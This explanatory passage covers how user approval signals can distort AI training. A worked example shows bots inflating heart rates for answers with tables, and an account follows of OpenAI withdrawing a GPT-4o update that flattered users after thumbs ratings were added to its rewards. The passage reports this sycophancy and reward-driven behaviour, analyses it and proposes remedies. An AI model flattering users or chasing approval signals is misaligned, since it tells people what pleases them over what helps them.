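Suppose automated accounts receive 1% of messages in each group. They leave hearts on 5% of the answers without tables and 10% of those with them, while people leave hearts on 0.1% of all answers and don't care about tables. The old model uses tables in 1% of its answers and the new one in 36%. The heart rates are

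old model: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.10) = 0.150%

new model: 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × (0.64 × 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.10) = 0.167%

Hearts rise by 12%, more than in Meta's test of its moderate weight, although people like the two models equally.

The developer can avoid this by showing verified people both models' answers to the same prompts, without saying which model wrote which. This comparison uses a different measure from the one in training, so the same bots can't affect both.

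### Approval from real people can mislead too

User feedback can cause problems even without bots. OpenAI added thumbs ratings to the rewards for a GPT-4o update, then withdrew the update in April 2025 because it flattered users. OpenAI says that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, and doesn't mention automated feedback in its account.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for flattery, its other evaluations looked good, and it decided that the positive signals from users outweighed the testers' doubts. It later changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and then withdrew the update.

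Verifying that every thumbs-up came from a person probably wouldn't have prevented this. If people enjoy an answer that validates their anger, a panel of verified users may prefer it too, and 384 judgements would measure that preference accurately. Even with bots removed, feedback shows what people approve of at the time, which can differ from what helps them.

The developer has to choose the question as carefully as the people who answer it. Expert testers can judge answers against a written standard of behaviour, and OpenAI has said that their concerns can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A developer could measure this by asking verified users a week later whether the advice had helped, although a rapid training schedule leaves little time for that.
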